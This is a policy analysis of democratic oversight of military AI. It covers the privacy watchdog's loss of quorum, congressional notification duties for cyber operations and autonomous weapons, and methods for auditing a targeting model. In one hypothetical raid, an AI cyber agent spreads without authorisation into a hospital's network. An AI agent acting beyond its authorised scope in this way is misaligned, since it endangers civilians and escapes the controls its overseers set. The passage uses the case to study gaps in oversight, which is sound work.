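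The appeal then waited while the Supreme Court considered Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In June 2026 the court ruled for the president in that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, holding that Congress may not protect members of agencies like the commission from removal if they exercise executive power (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*). On 13 November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the PCLOB members. Four days later, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) reported that a panel of judges was considering removals at two small boards, presumably including the PCLOB.

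PCLOB still publishes staff reports under a policy it adopted in October 2024, while it had a quorum, which allows them as long as one member remains. Williams has defended the arrangement, noting that members have always relied on a professional staff of lawyers, analysts and technologists. In April 2026 the staff issued the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), about a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. The staff found the programme valuable and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched the data for information about Americans too rarely. Those searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

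An official at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, called it "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The staff's warning could still be correct. After such a steep fall, one can reasonably ask whether the FBI is missing something. But Franklin told The Record that when five members reported on the same law in 2023, three wrote separate statements. In 2026 the board had no second member to disagree, and a reader without a clearance cannot tell whether a full board would have reached the same conclusion.

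A president who dislikes a board can therefore silence it under a strict quorum rule by removing members, or, under a loose rule, keep a member he likes and let her speak for the board. A new committee could allow its staff to continue inspections without a quorum but forbid anyone to issue findings in its name. PCLOB partly did this by labelling the April document a staff report and listing the board's only member.

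### Powers, appointments and dissent

Officials can ignore a committee that only advises them, as the White House did for more than a year after PCLOB called for an end to the telephone programme. They could not ignore a veto, which could stop an unsafe weapon but could also delay one that troops urgently need. Voters could not remove the committee's members if its decision led to a lost battle. The ministry would also have a strong reason to resist handing over any document that might lead to a veto. It is probably better to let the committee only advise, but to require the minister to answer serious findings in writing within 30 days and to sign personally for any system used against its advice.

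An ad hoc committee can include the right specialists for one system, and a busy professor is more likely to agree to serve for three months than for six years. But a first Top Secret clearance takes about eight months, so a committee formed after an accident may spend that long waiting for clearances. A standing committee already has its clearances and can remember what officials promised last time, though its members may grow too friendly with those officials. The ministry could keep a small permanent committee and clear a larger pool of specialists to call on.

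Ministers tend to trust committee members they have chosen and may show them more, but they can also choose people who will not cause trouble. A legislature is further from the programme, but its parties may fail to agree on anyone. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reports that the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had this problem under both Bush and Obama. Scientific academies and the national audit office could each propose names to the legislature, with the first name on the list taking the seat if the legislature does not choose within 90 days. In the United States this would work only for a purely advisory committee, because the constitution allows only the president, the courts and heads of departments to appoint federal officers.

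If every member has a clearance, they can all read the same evidence and argue about it as equals. But requiring clearances excludes most foreigners, people who refuse lifelong secrecy, and perhaps the civilian-harm investigator whom families in a war zone trust most. If the committee included uncleared members, they would be voting on evidence they had not seen. PCLOB's public workshop suggests a better role for uncleared people, who could propose questions before the review and criticise the public version afterwards, while only cleared members vote on the findings.

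A unanimous report is harder for a ministry to dismiss, and members who must agree have to take each other's objections seriously. However, requiring unanimity also lets the most cautious member weaken every sentence. A recorded dissent is especially valuable in secret work, because it may be the public's only sign that the evidence was mixed. The 2014 dissents did not stop Congress from acting on the majority's main recommendation. The committee should publish the vote on each main finding, and the ministry should have to clear dissents by the same deadline as the report so that it cannot hold one back.

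### A similar board for national-security AI

Just Security proposed during the Biden administration that Congress either expand PCLOB or create a similar body for AI. The body would cover AI in all national security systems, from the decision to deploy a system through its later updates, and could recommend that agencies stop using one. All its members would work full time. They would have a clear right to training data, test records and models, and could subpoena documents from suppliers through the attorney general. Each agency would name a senior official to notify the body of existing and planned systems. The body would also have to seek declassification of its reports. Critics, including one of its own members, had faulted PCLOB for not seeking to declassify its report on XKeyscore, an NSA search tool.

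Most of this proposal would fix real weaknesses. Only one PCLOB member had ever served a full six years, and the article plausibly attributes some of the turnover to part-time work. Full-time service also has a drawback, since a machine learning researcher who stops doing research for six years will fall behind. The illustrative committee therefore has only three full-time members, while the proposal would address the problem with a separate committee of outside technical experts.

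The scale of the work is a harder problem. PCLOB had issued eight public reports and four follow-up assessments, about one document a year since it began work in 2012. The Defense Department alone has hundreds of uses of AI. Many of those are presumably office tools that need no outside review, but reviewing even 40 serious systems at that pace would take about 40 years. A new board would have to choose a few systems to examine fully and check the ministry's own testing of the rest.

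The proposal would also need a different purpose for military AI. Its test is whether the need for a system outweighs the risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and PCLOB has in practice concentrated on people in the United States. A review with that focus could miss the deaths of civilians abroad. The law should require the board to consider civilian deaths, compliance with the law of armed conflict, and whether the system works.

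The proposal also doesn't address what happens if a president removes the members. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect members of a board that had power to halt a weapon, since that looks like executive power. The case for protecting a purely advisory board is stronger if Congress writes the protection into the statute, which it failed to do for PCLOB. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

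Congress could avoid the problem by putting the board in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss. Such a board could not give the armed forces orders, and it would see only what Congress can make the executive disclose about a secret programme.

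## Giving legislatures legal access to programmes and operations

A legislature's right to see secrets often covers programmes but not operations. A programme is the work of building, buying and testing a system, and an operation is one use of it. A committee might see every miss rate for a recognition model and still have no right to ask whether commanders used it in the rain during a particular operation.

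Governments have reasons for drawing the line there. A leak about a programme usually deprives the armed forces of an advantage, while a leak about an ongoing operation can get people killed. Commanders also don't want politicians second-guessing them during a fight, and some politicians would rather not share the blame. But the line does more harm with AI than with a rifle, because a learned model's error rate depends heavily on where and when people use it.

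### Six oversight bodies compared

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, which Samarjeet Malik and four colleagues published in October 2026, compares oversight bodies in six democracies. Five oversee intelligence agencies, and the sixth, India's, oversees the defence ministry. The paper scores each body on five criteria: a legal right to classified material, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings, and a remit that covers AI or cyber operations.

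| Body | Right to secrets | Can compel evidence | Closed sessions | Public findings | Remit over AI or cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the Prime Minister's review | Includes the National Cyber Force, but not ongoing operations |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited | Partial |
| India's Standing Committee on Defence | No | No | No | No | No |
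| Germany's Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Government must inform it, but can refuse | No | Yes | Limited | Intelligence services only, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| France's Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | Limited | Yes | Limited | Excludes ongoing operations |
| Australia's Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Includes the signals agency, but not particular operations |

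Of the six oversight bodies, all except India's have some right to information and can meet in private, which Malik and his co-authors at first found encouraging. They then considered a harder case, in which a government authorises an autonomous cyber weapon and must by law notify the oversight body within 72 hours. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the weapon and who commanded it, and had assessed whether the expected harm was proportionate. It would also describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. Malik and his co-authors concluded that at most one of the six, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only when the operation counts as covert action.

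### How the laws keep operations out

Britain's Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the committee examine a particular operation if the committee and the Prime Minister both agree that it "is not part of any ongoing intelligence or security operation". As Malik and colleagues point out, this gives the head of the government a veto over scrutiny of the government. They don't mention that the committee may also consider an operation if the Prime Minister asks it to, or if an agency or department volunteers the information. A British minister could therefore lawfully tell the committee about a cyber weapon on the day of its launch, though the committee cannot insist on being told.

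Australia's rule is much stricter. The Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars the committee from reviewing operations that "have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken", so it cannot review a failed cyber attack even years later. France withholds information about current operations and the government's instructions about them, which would include their authorisation.

Canada, which is not among the six, has a more flexible rule. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is an ongoing operation and the minister finds that a review would harm national security. The minister must then give the committee reasons, and must let the review go ahead once the operation ends. But the same act lets a minister withhold certain operational information, including plans for military operations in an armed conflict,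 if disclosing it to the committee would harm national security.

The count of "at most one" depends on scores the authors assigned themselves. To check these scores, they asked three separate copies of a large language model to score the six bodies on the five criteria and to answer a further question, whether each body may lawfully receive material about a current or proposed operation. All three copies agreed on 30 of the 36 answers. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence. The copies' answers exactly matched the authors' scores only 53 per cent of the time, mostly because the authors were more generous. On the question about operations, all three copies answered "yes" for the United States, "partial" for Germany and "no" for the rest.

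Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this does not replace a second human coder. It is probably weaker evidence than readers would infer from the kappa, because copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. All three copies answered "no" for Britain, despite the route for volunteered information.

A comparison built mainly on intelligence committees understates what some legislatures can learn about their armed forces. Germany's panel cannot look at military cyber units, but the full parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. The French constitution requires the government to inform parliament of a military intervention abroad within three days of its start. But neither rule was designed for AI, and a government might argue that a cyber attack falls outside both.

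### The American split between spies and soldiers

US law puts intelligence activities under Title 50 of the federal code and the armed forces under Title 10. An AI agent could break into the same foreign network under either. If the president approves the break-in as covert action, the executive normally informs the two intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the executive may at first tell only eight people: the four party leaders in Congress, and the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. If Cyber Command carries out the break-in as a "traditional military activity", the reports go to the defence committees instead. Lawyers have argued for years about the boundary between covert action and traditional military activity.

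Malik and colleagues contrast two reporting requirements in Title 10. Section 130f requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military operation", a category centred on killing or capturing particular people. Section 484 requires quarterly briefings on offensive and significant defensive cyber operations. Under Section 484 alone, Congress might hear about a cyber attack on 1 January only after 31 March, as one item in a quarterly summary.

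The contrast is real but overstated, because Title 10 sets two more deadlines for notifying Congress that the paper does not mention. Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Broadly, this is an operation outside the places where American forces are already fighting that carries a substantial risk of, for example, collateral effects or political retaliation. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours of using any cyber capability as a weapon, if military lawyers have approved it for that purpose. Congress has therefore already accepted that it can be told about individual cyber operations quickly.

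A narrower gap remains. The department itself judges whether an operation is risky enough to count as sensitive. An agent that enters a network and waits there for months may trigger neither 48-hour rule, since officials can say that nobody has yet used it as a weapon. Both 48-hour periods start when the operation happens, so Congress is not told when someone authorises software to choose targets by itself.

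### Reporting duties on autonomous weapons

Congress has also created two duties specifically for autonomous weapons. Section 1066 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The department must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, rejected or excused from review, and those still under review.

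The other duty comes from section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, gives the secretary 30 days to tell the defence committees about any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the annual reports.

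These duties are useful, and the waiver notice could become one of the few routine public records of an autonomous weapon if the committees choose to release it. But troops may have used the weapon for a month before Congress learns of the waiver, and the law does not require any account of what happened in that month. Both duties also depend on categories in the department's own policy, which leaves out cyber tools and most decision-support systems, so Maven Smart System could rank targets throughout a war without appearing in either report.

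Another weakness is that the senior review exists only because the directive requires it. If a future secretary abolished the review, there would be no waivers to report.

### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

Drafts of the next defence act address several of these problems. In the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, Section 1513 would make the department update its policies to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Section 1501 would set up a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to use in the field.

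In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension to targeting software a "big change". He pointed out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. Software that does their job removes those checks unless someone adds new ones. Bill Bender, a retired general who was the Air Force's chief information officer, told the magazine that such systems need legislative oversight "at a minimum". He worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

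The Senate committee's June draft would instead write the senior review into law, which would stop a secretary from abolishing it by memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to let a human intervene and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that the systems work against an adapting enemy, though the department's budget request that year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The draft also supports the use of these technologies, directing the department to "maximize uses" of them.

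None of this was law in early December. The Senate committee reported its bill on 15 June (U.S. Senate, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), and the full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Both chambers released new versions on 8 December, with differences still to settle (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). The rules on targeting software and incident reporting bind nobody until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law. Their value to a legislature will depend heavily on whether committees can read the incident reports themselves or only the department's summary.

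The December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers the expert boards. One section would put the Pentagon's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board into statute, so the secretary could no longer abolish it without Congress. Another would modify the role of JASON.

### Two Senate bills with different clocks

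Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. It covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, which include support for lethal targeting, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own networks, and autonomous weapons. A senior official would have to approve each application in writing before it is used in operations, after checking that it has been tested, has undergone legal review and keeps adequate logs.

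The bill would require the secretary to notify both Armed Services committees 15 days before the first deployment of a category of high-consequence AI. In extraordinary circumstances, he could notify them up to 48 hours afterwards but would have to state the reasons. The notice would describe the mission, the tests, the known limitations and the people accountable for decisions.

The department could avoid giving much of this notice by reading "category" broadly. The bill's own list treats all AI that supports lethal targeting as one category, so the department could argue that it deployed that category years ago with Maven and need not notify Congress of a new targeting system. Congress would hear much more if the secretary defined the categories narrowly, but the bill leaves that largely to him.

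Gillibrand's bill is tougher on autonomous weapons. It would ban them with some exceptions, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. Thirty days before fielding an exempt system, the secretary would have to certify that it met the bill's conditions. Congress would have to approve any other autonomous weapon through a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years.

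Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, on 8 June. The bill would require the department to report every six months to the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees in each chamber, but would not require notice of individual deployments. The reports would include after-action accounts of significant uses of AI, with details of any that killed or injured civilians. The bill exempts cyber capabilities from its design and approval rules, although they could still appear in the reports.

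Schiff's bill is stronger on what happens after approval. If a weapon's algorithms, targets, mission or environment changed materially, its earlier approval would no longer count. Within about a year of enactment, the department would have to state whether each AI weapon in use complied, and stop using any that it could not say complied. This might lead to a serious review, or officials might sign the forms without examining the weapons closely.

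The Senate referred both bills to its Armed Services Committee, and neither has become law. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's defence bill prohibits AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but leaves out Gillibrand's ban on using AI to select nuclear targets.

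### One raid, and who hears about it

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the deputy secretary waives the senior review for a new drone that finds and attacks missile launchers by itself. On 8 March officials authorise a raid in a country where the United States is not otherwise fighting. On 10 March a Cyber Command AI agent disables the country's air-defence computers, and the drones destroy six launchers and a lorry carrying pipes, killing its driver. On 12 March the department discovers that the agent has spread to a hospital's network without authorisation.

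The table gives the latest date for each notice. The last four rows assume that the proposals had become law in time.

| Rule | Who learns | By when | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections 395 and 396, cyber notices | Defence committees | 12 March | That the cyber attack happened, if it meets either legal test |
| Section 1061, waiver notice | Defence committees | 31 March | Why officials waived the drone's review, and for how long |
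| Section 484, cyber briefing | Defence committees | After 31 March | A summary of the quarter's cyber operations |
| Section 1066, annual report | Defence committees | End of 2027 | That the drone received a waiver |
| S. 4656, deployment notice | Armed Services committees | 23 February, or 12 March in an emergency | The agent's mission, tests and safeguards, if it is the first of its category |
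| S. 4656, incident notice | Armed Services committees | 19 March | That the agent spread to the hospital |
| S. 4697, half-yearly report | Six committees | Within about six months | How the systems performed, and the driver's death |
| Malik and colleagues' proposed notice | One designated committee | 11 March | The agent's intended targets and foreseeable side effects |

The president would probably also send Congress a report within 48 hours under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The report would cover the reasons for the raid and its legal basis, but would not have to mention the software. Section 130f would probably not apply to the drones, since nobody sent them to target a particular person.

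Under current law, the committees could know about the cyber attack by 12 March and about the waiver by the end of the month. They would not learn from any notice in the upper half of the table that the drone had mistaken a lorry for a launcher. They might not learn it under Gillibrand's bill either, because its definition of an incident focuses on theft, tampering and alarming behaviour by a model, and does not clearly cover an ordinary mistake by a recognition program. However, the bill would have banned this drone unless Congress had approved it by name, so the raid could not lawfully have gone ahead in this form. Schiff's bill would require a report of the driver's death, but perhaps not until September.

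If the CIA had run the cyber attack as covert action, the intelligence committees would normally have known before 10 March, and the defence committees might not have been told. Under the Australian rules, a similar operation by the signals agency would never fall within the committee's remit.

### Speed, leaks and temporary deferral

Whether notification slows operations depends on the kind of notice. A notice sent after authorisation takes staff time but does not delay operations. Requiring fifteen days' warning could cause a delay, although the emergency exception in Gillibrand's bill removes most of it. The bill's joint resolutions would be slow even on its expedited schedule, which gives a committee up to 20 days before the full chamber can take over. That could be too long during a war, but the resolutions would leave the decision to people whom voters can remove.

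A better practical objection is the number of notices. If every AI-assisted strike needed its own, the first day of the war in Iran would have produced more than 1,000, and nobody would have read them. It would make more sense to require a notice when a system first enters operations, and again when its algorithms, targets, mission or environment change materially. Under Schiff's bill, nearly the same list of changes would trigger a new review of a weapon.

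The risk of leaks is harder to judge, because the public cannot see how often secret briefings lead to them. Congress already receives written notice of raids to kill or capture named people, which are among the most sensitive operations. But that notice arrives after the raid is over. A cyber agent may stay in a foreign network for a year, and one careless remark could expose it at any point. The government could at first notify only a few senior members of such operations, as it can with covert action.

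Malik and colleagues suggest combining early notice with Canada's rule. The committee would receive the authorisation record within 72 hours. The minister could postpone the committee's review during the operation, but would have to give reasons and allow the review once the operation ended. This answers much of the worry about second-guessing, since nobody would question a commander during a fight. It also fixes the main weakness of the Canadian system, which is that a committee has to know about an operation before it can ask to review it.

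The paper acknowledges that if the duty began only after officials had made some internal finding, a government could evade it by never making the finding. It would therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself and let the committee question, in private, the people who carried out the internal checks. Anyone can write that a proportionality assessment took place, but a false account is harder to keep up when several people have to answer detailed questions about it. The paper identifies no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. Political scientists have long observed that legislators prefer to wait for complaints, since looking for problems takes time and wins few votes.

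The Canadian rule was written for operations that end, but an AI targeting system may run every day for years, and a minister could honestly call it an ongoing operation the whole time. Even a one-year postponement could defeat the review, because by then the supplier might have replaced the model several times and the unit might have deleted its logs.

A law based on Canada's could deal with this by limiting each postponement to, say, 90 days and requiring fresh reasons for every renewal. It should also require the ministry to preserve the evidence from the day of authorisation. For the March raid, the ministry would have to keep the exact version of the drone's model, its settings, the images it received, the scores it gave to the launchers and the lorry, and a record of what the operators saw and did.

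## Examining an AI system inside a secure facility

Suppose a committee sends its machine learning specialist to examine a recognition model that marks missile launchers for an operator to confirm. She works in a secure facility, a guarded room where she can read classified files but cannot use her own phone or laptop or take her notes home. The computers there probably won't have her usual software, and security staff may need weeks to approve it, so she should send a list of the tools and records she needs well before she arrives.

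### The exact version and its intended use

The reviewer first has to establish which version of the system she is examining. Two copies of a model with the same name can behave differently if someone has retrained one, connected it to a different camera, or lowered the score at which the software alerts an operator. She should record the alert score, the versions of the surrounding software, and a hash of the model file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. She can then compare the hash with those of the copies in the field and the copy that passed the official tests. If her copy's hash differs from the tested copy's, the test reports describe a different model.

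It may be harder to find out which data trained the model. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical targeting AI through the planning documents that US defence software programmes must produce. They rated the official guidance as explicit on testing AI, but only partial on data rights, traceability, upkeep and human oversight. The guidance did not clearly require a record linking each dataset to the model it trained and to the software in the field. One analyst made all the ratings. They cover only the written rules, and a programme office may keep such records without being required to. The reviewer should ask for the records early, because someone will have to reconstruct any that don't exist.

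She also needs a written description of the intended use: which objects the model must find, in what region and weather, and what the operator does with an alarm. Sometimes nobody has written one. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, told auditors the department first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. If there is no description, the reviewer can draft one and ask the responsible commander to sign it before she runs any tests. Otherwise officials can answer every bad result by saying they never meant to use the model that way.

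### Raw results and unseen data

A test report usually gives totals, but the raw results list every image with its correct label, the model's score and the test conditions, so the reviewer can tally them in ways the testers did not. She should also ask for the original test plans, including those for tests the programme abandoned. A team that ran six tests and reported only the best two could write an accurate but misleading report.

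She then runs her own tests on images that the developer has never seen. These tests matter because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it does well in one setting can make it worse in others, even ones that its training data covered, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains. For example, a weapon trained on many kinds of terrain but validated only in temperate Europe may do badly in the tropics. Even secret images stop being a fair test if the developer learns the score after each attempt, so she should keep some back for the final version.

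Surveillance images collected after training ended are a good source of test data. Two analysts who have not seen the model's answers should label them separately. Otherwise, the reviewer may only be measuring how often analysts agree with the software.

GAO found a civilian example of a model with regional weaknesses. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model to assess building damage from aerial images. They found that it was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be inaccurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but did not document the problem, and the agency extended its use of the supplier by a year. Staff elsewhere who used the same contract might have had to discover the fault themselves. The agency has since retired the system.

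A general-purpose language model needs different tests, because it can answer the same question differently each time. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that there are no well-defined, universal tests of AI yet. The reviewer can take real requests from the logs, give each one to the model twenty times with small changes in wording, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. Grading is slow, because a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one.

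### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the tests show that the launcher model marks 95 per cent of real launchers (its sensitivity) and leaves 98 per cent of other vehicles unmarked (its specificity). In the field it scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers.

- Launchers marked: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- Other vehicles marked: 0.02 × 9,900 = 198
- Share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32%

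About two in three alarms are false because other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to one. The share of false alarms changes a great deal with the number of launchers.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers marked | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The calculation assumes that the model performs as well in the field as in the test and that it classifies each vehicle only once. A drone that films the same lorry for ten minutes gives the model many chances to mistake it for a launcher. The reviewer needs several secret inputs: the error rates in each kind of weather and terrain, the alert score, the number of vehicles scanned, and the intelligence estimate of how many launchers the enemy has there. Officials may be especially reluctant to share that estimate. If they refuse,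 she can still calculate a range from low and high guesses, as in the table.

A model may still be useful when only 32 per cent of its alarms are right. An analyst who looks at the 293 marked vehicles has 97 per cent fewer to check than one who looks at all 10,000, but misses five launchers. The danger is that someone will treat an alarm as an identification. If the analyst dismisses nine in ten of the false alarms and keeps all the real ones, 95 launchers and about 20 other vehicles remain, so 83 per cent of those alarms are right. But this works only if the analyst judges the vehicles independently of the software.

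### What 300 clean records prove

The operational logs show how people used the model. Suppose they contain 50,000 identifications that operators approved, and the reviewer draws 300 at random, checks each against later evidence and finds no errors.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 correct records is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent. She can therefore rule out error rates above roughly 1 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, but the 50,000 records could still contain about 500 errors. Dividing three by the number of clean records gives approximately the same limit. To rule out an error rate above 0.1 per cent, she would need about 3,000 records, all of them correct.

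This assumes that she drew the sample from the complete log, that the errors are independent, and that she would recognise every error she saw. If she would recognise only half of them, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent. Errors on the same mission often have the same cause, so 300 records from ten missions provide much less evidence than 300 from separate missions. The sample may also contain few records from the conditions that matter most. If only 20 of the 300 came from foggy days, the error rate in fog could still be 14 per cent. She can draw extra records from foggy days and report them separately to address this.

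To do any of this, the reviewer needs an index of the whole log, so that she can draw the sample herself, and she needs to know which model version produced each record. She also needs evidence of what each object turned out to be, such as later imagery, intercepted calls or reports from the ground. This evidence is often the hardest to get, because nobody may have gone to look. She should count objects without it as unknown, not as correct. If 60 of the 300 are unknown, she has checked only 240, and the other 60 may well be the harder cases.

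### Explanations, approvals and automation bias

Some software offers an explanation with its output, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the score, or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. The reviewer should test these explanations. If the heat map highlights a shadow, she can edit out the shadow and run the image again. If the score drops sharply, the model was probably relying on it. She learns little from an explanation she cannot test, because it may sound sensible without describing what produced the score. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that real-world performance should take precedence over interpretability, which still lacks good standards for complex models.

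An approval record normally gives the operator's name, the time and the decision. It proves that someone approved the suggestion, but not that they examined it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) repeats reports of officers in an active conflict who approved an AI system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that early reports of decisions in seconds with Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases of suspected combatants, were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. Even complete logs of approval times need careful interpretation, because a twenty-second approval might follow an hour of work by another analyst, and a ten-minute one might include a break.

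Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The advice was sometimes wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who took the same test three years earlier.

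On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures understate the bias because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. That is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice images right. The public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would give, and people who cannot tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, though a few practice images measure skill only roughly.

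The experiment may also make operators look more independent than they are. The cadets had to give an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the yellow box around the vehicle first and may never form a separate opinion. It also could not measure how often people miss something because the software did not flag it. However, many real operators have more than ten seconds and can consult colleagues.

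The reviewer should find out what operators believe about the model's testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they described it as still being tested. This is sensible if the description is true. But if a training course tells operators that the model is "98 per cent accurate" when two thirds of its alarms are false, even careful operators will trust it too much.

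A reliable model can also make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Expertise does not fully protect against this either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their earlier habits, so an exercise in the first month may not show how operators will behave a year later.

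Operators can also reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew rejected its output. The reviewer should therefore sample rejected suggestions as well as approved ones. The West Point experiment does not show how common such distrust is. Its figure for cadets rejecting correct advice, 44.4 per cent of trials, counts everyone who did not switch, apparently including those who already had the right answer.

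Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the records. The reviewer should see operators one at a time, without their superiors or the supplier's staff, and before they learn what she has found. She might ask when they last rejected a suggestion, what happened afterwards, and whether anyone praises them for speed. She can then check their answers against the logs. If an operator says he always looks at a second sensor, the log may show how often he opened it. She should also check whether the software makes operators record their own opinion before it shows the model's suggestion. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research on similar prompts, which aim to make people think before they accept advice.

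### Approved use and actual use

The reviewer next compares the logs with the legal opinion, the senior approvals and the signed description of use. She can sort the logs by place, date, weather, type of target and unit to look for uses that nobody approved. For example, the lawyer may have approved the model for the open sea, but a unit used it in a port. Or operators may have found that the model was also good at spotting fuel lorries and started using it for those, although nobody had tested it on them. That may have been a reasonable decision in a war, but her test results would not apply to that use.

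The supplier's contract will often be a poor standard for this comparison. Defense One reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts within 180 days. A lawful but untested use would not breach this term, as under OpenAI's agreement. The reviewer therefore has to rely on the department's own approvals, which is another reason to get the intended use in writing.

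### When an update needs a new review

The reviewer's findings apply to the version she examined, and the ministry may soon replace it. Directive 3000.09 calls for review after updates but, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, it does not define a "substantial" update. Lugo and Davis found a similar gap in the software-buying guidance, which tells programmes to monitor a model but only partly specifies what should trigger retraining.

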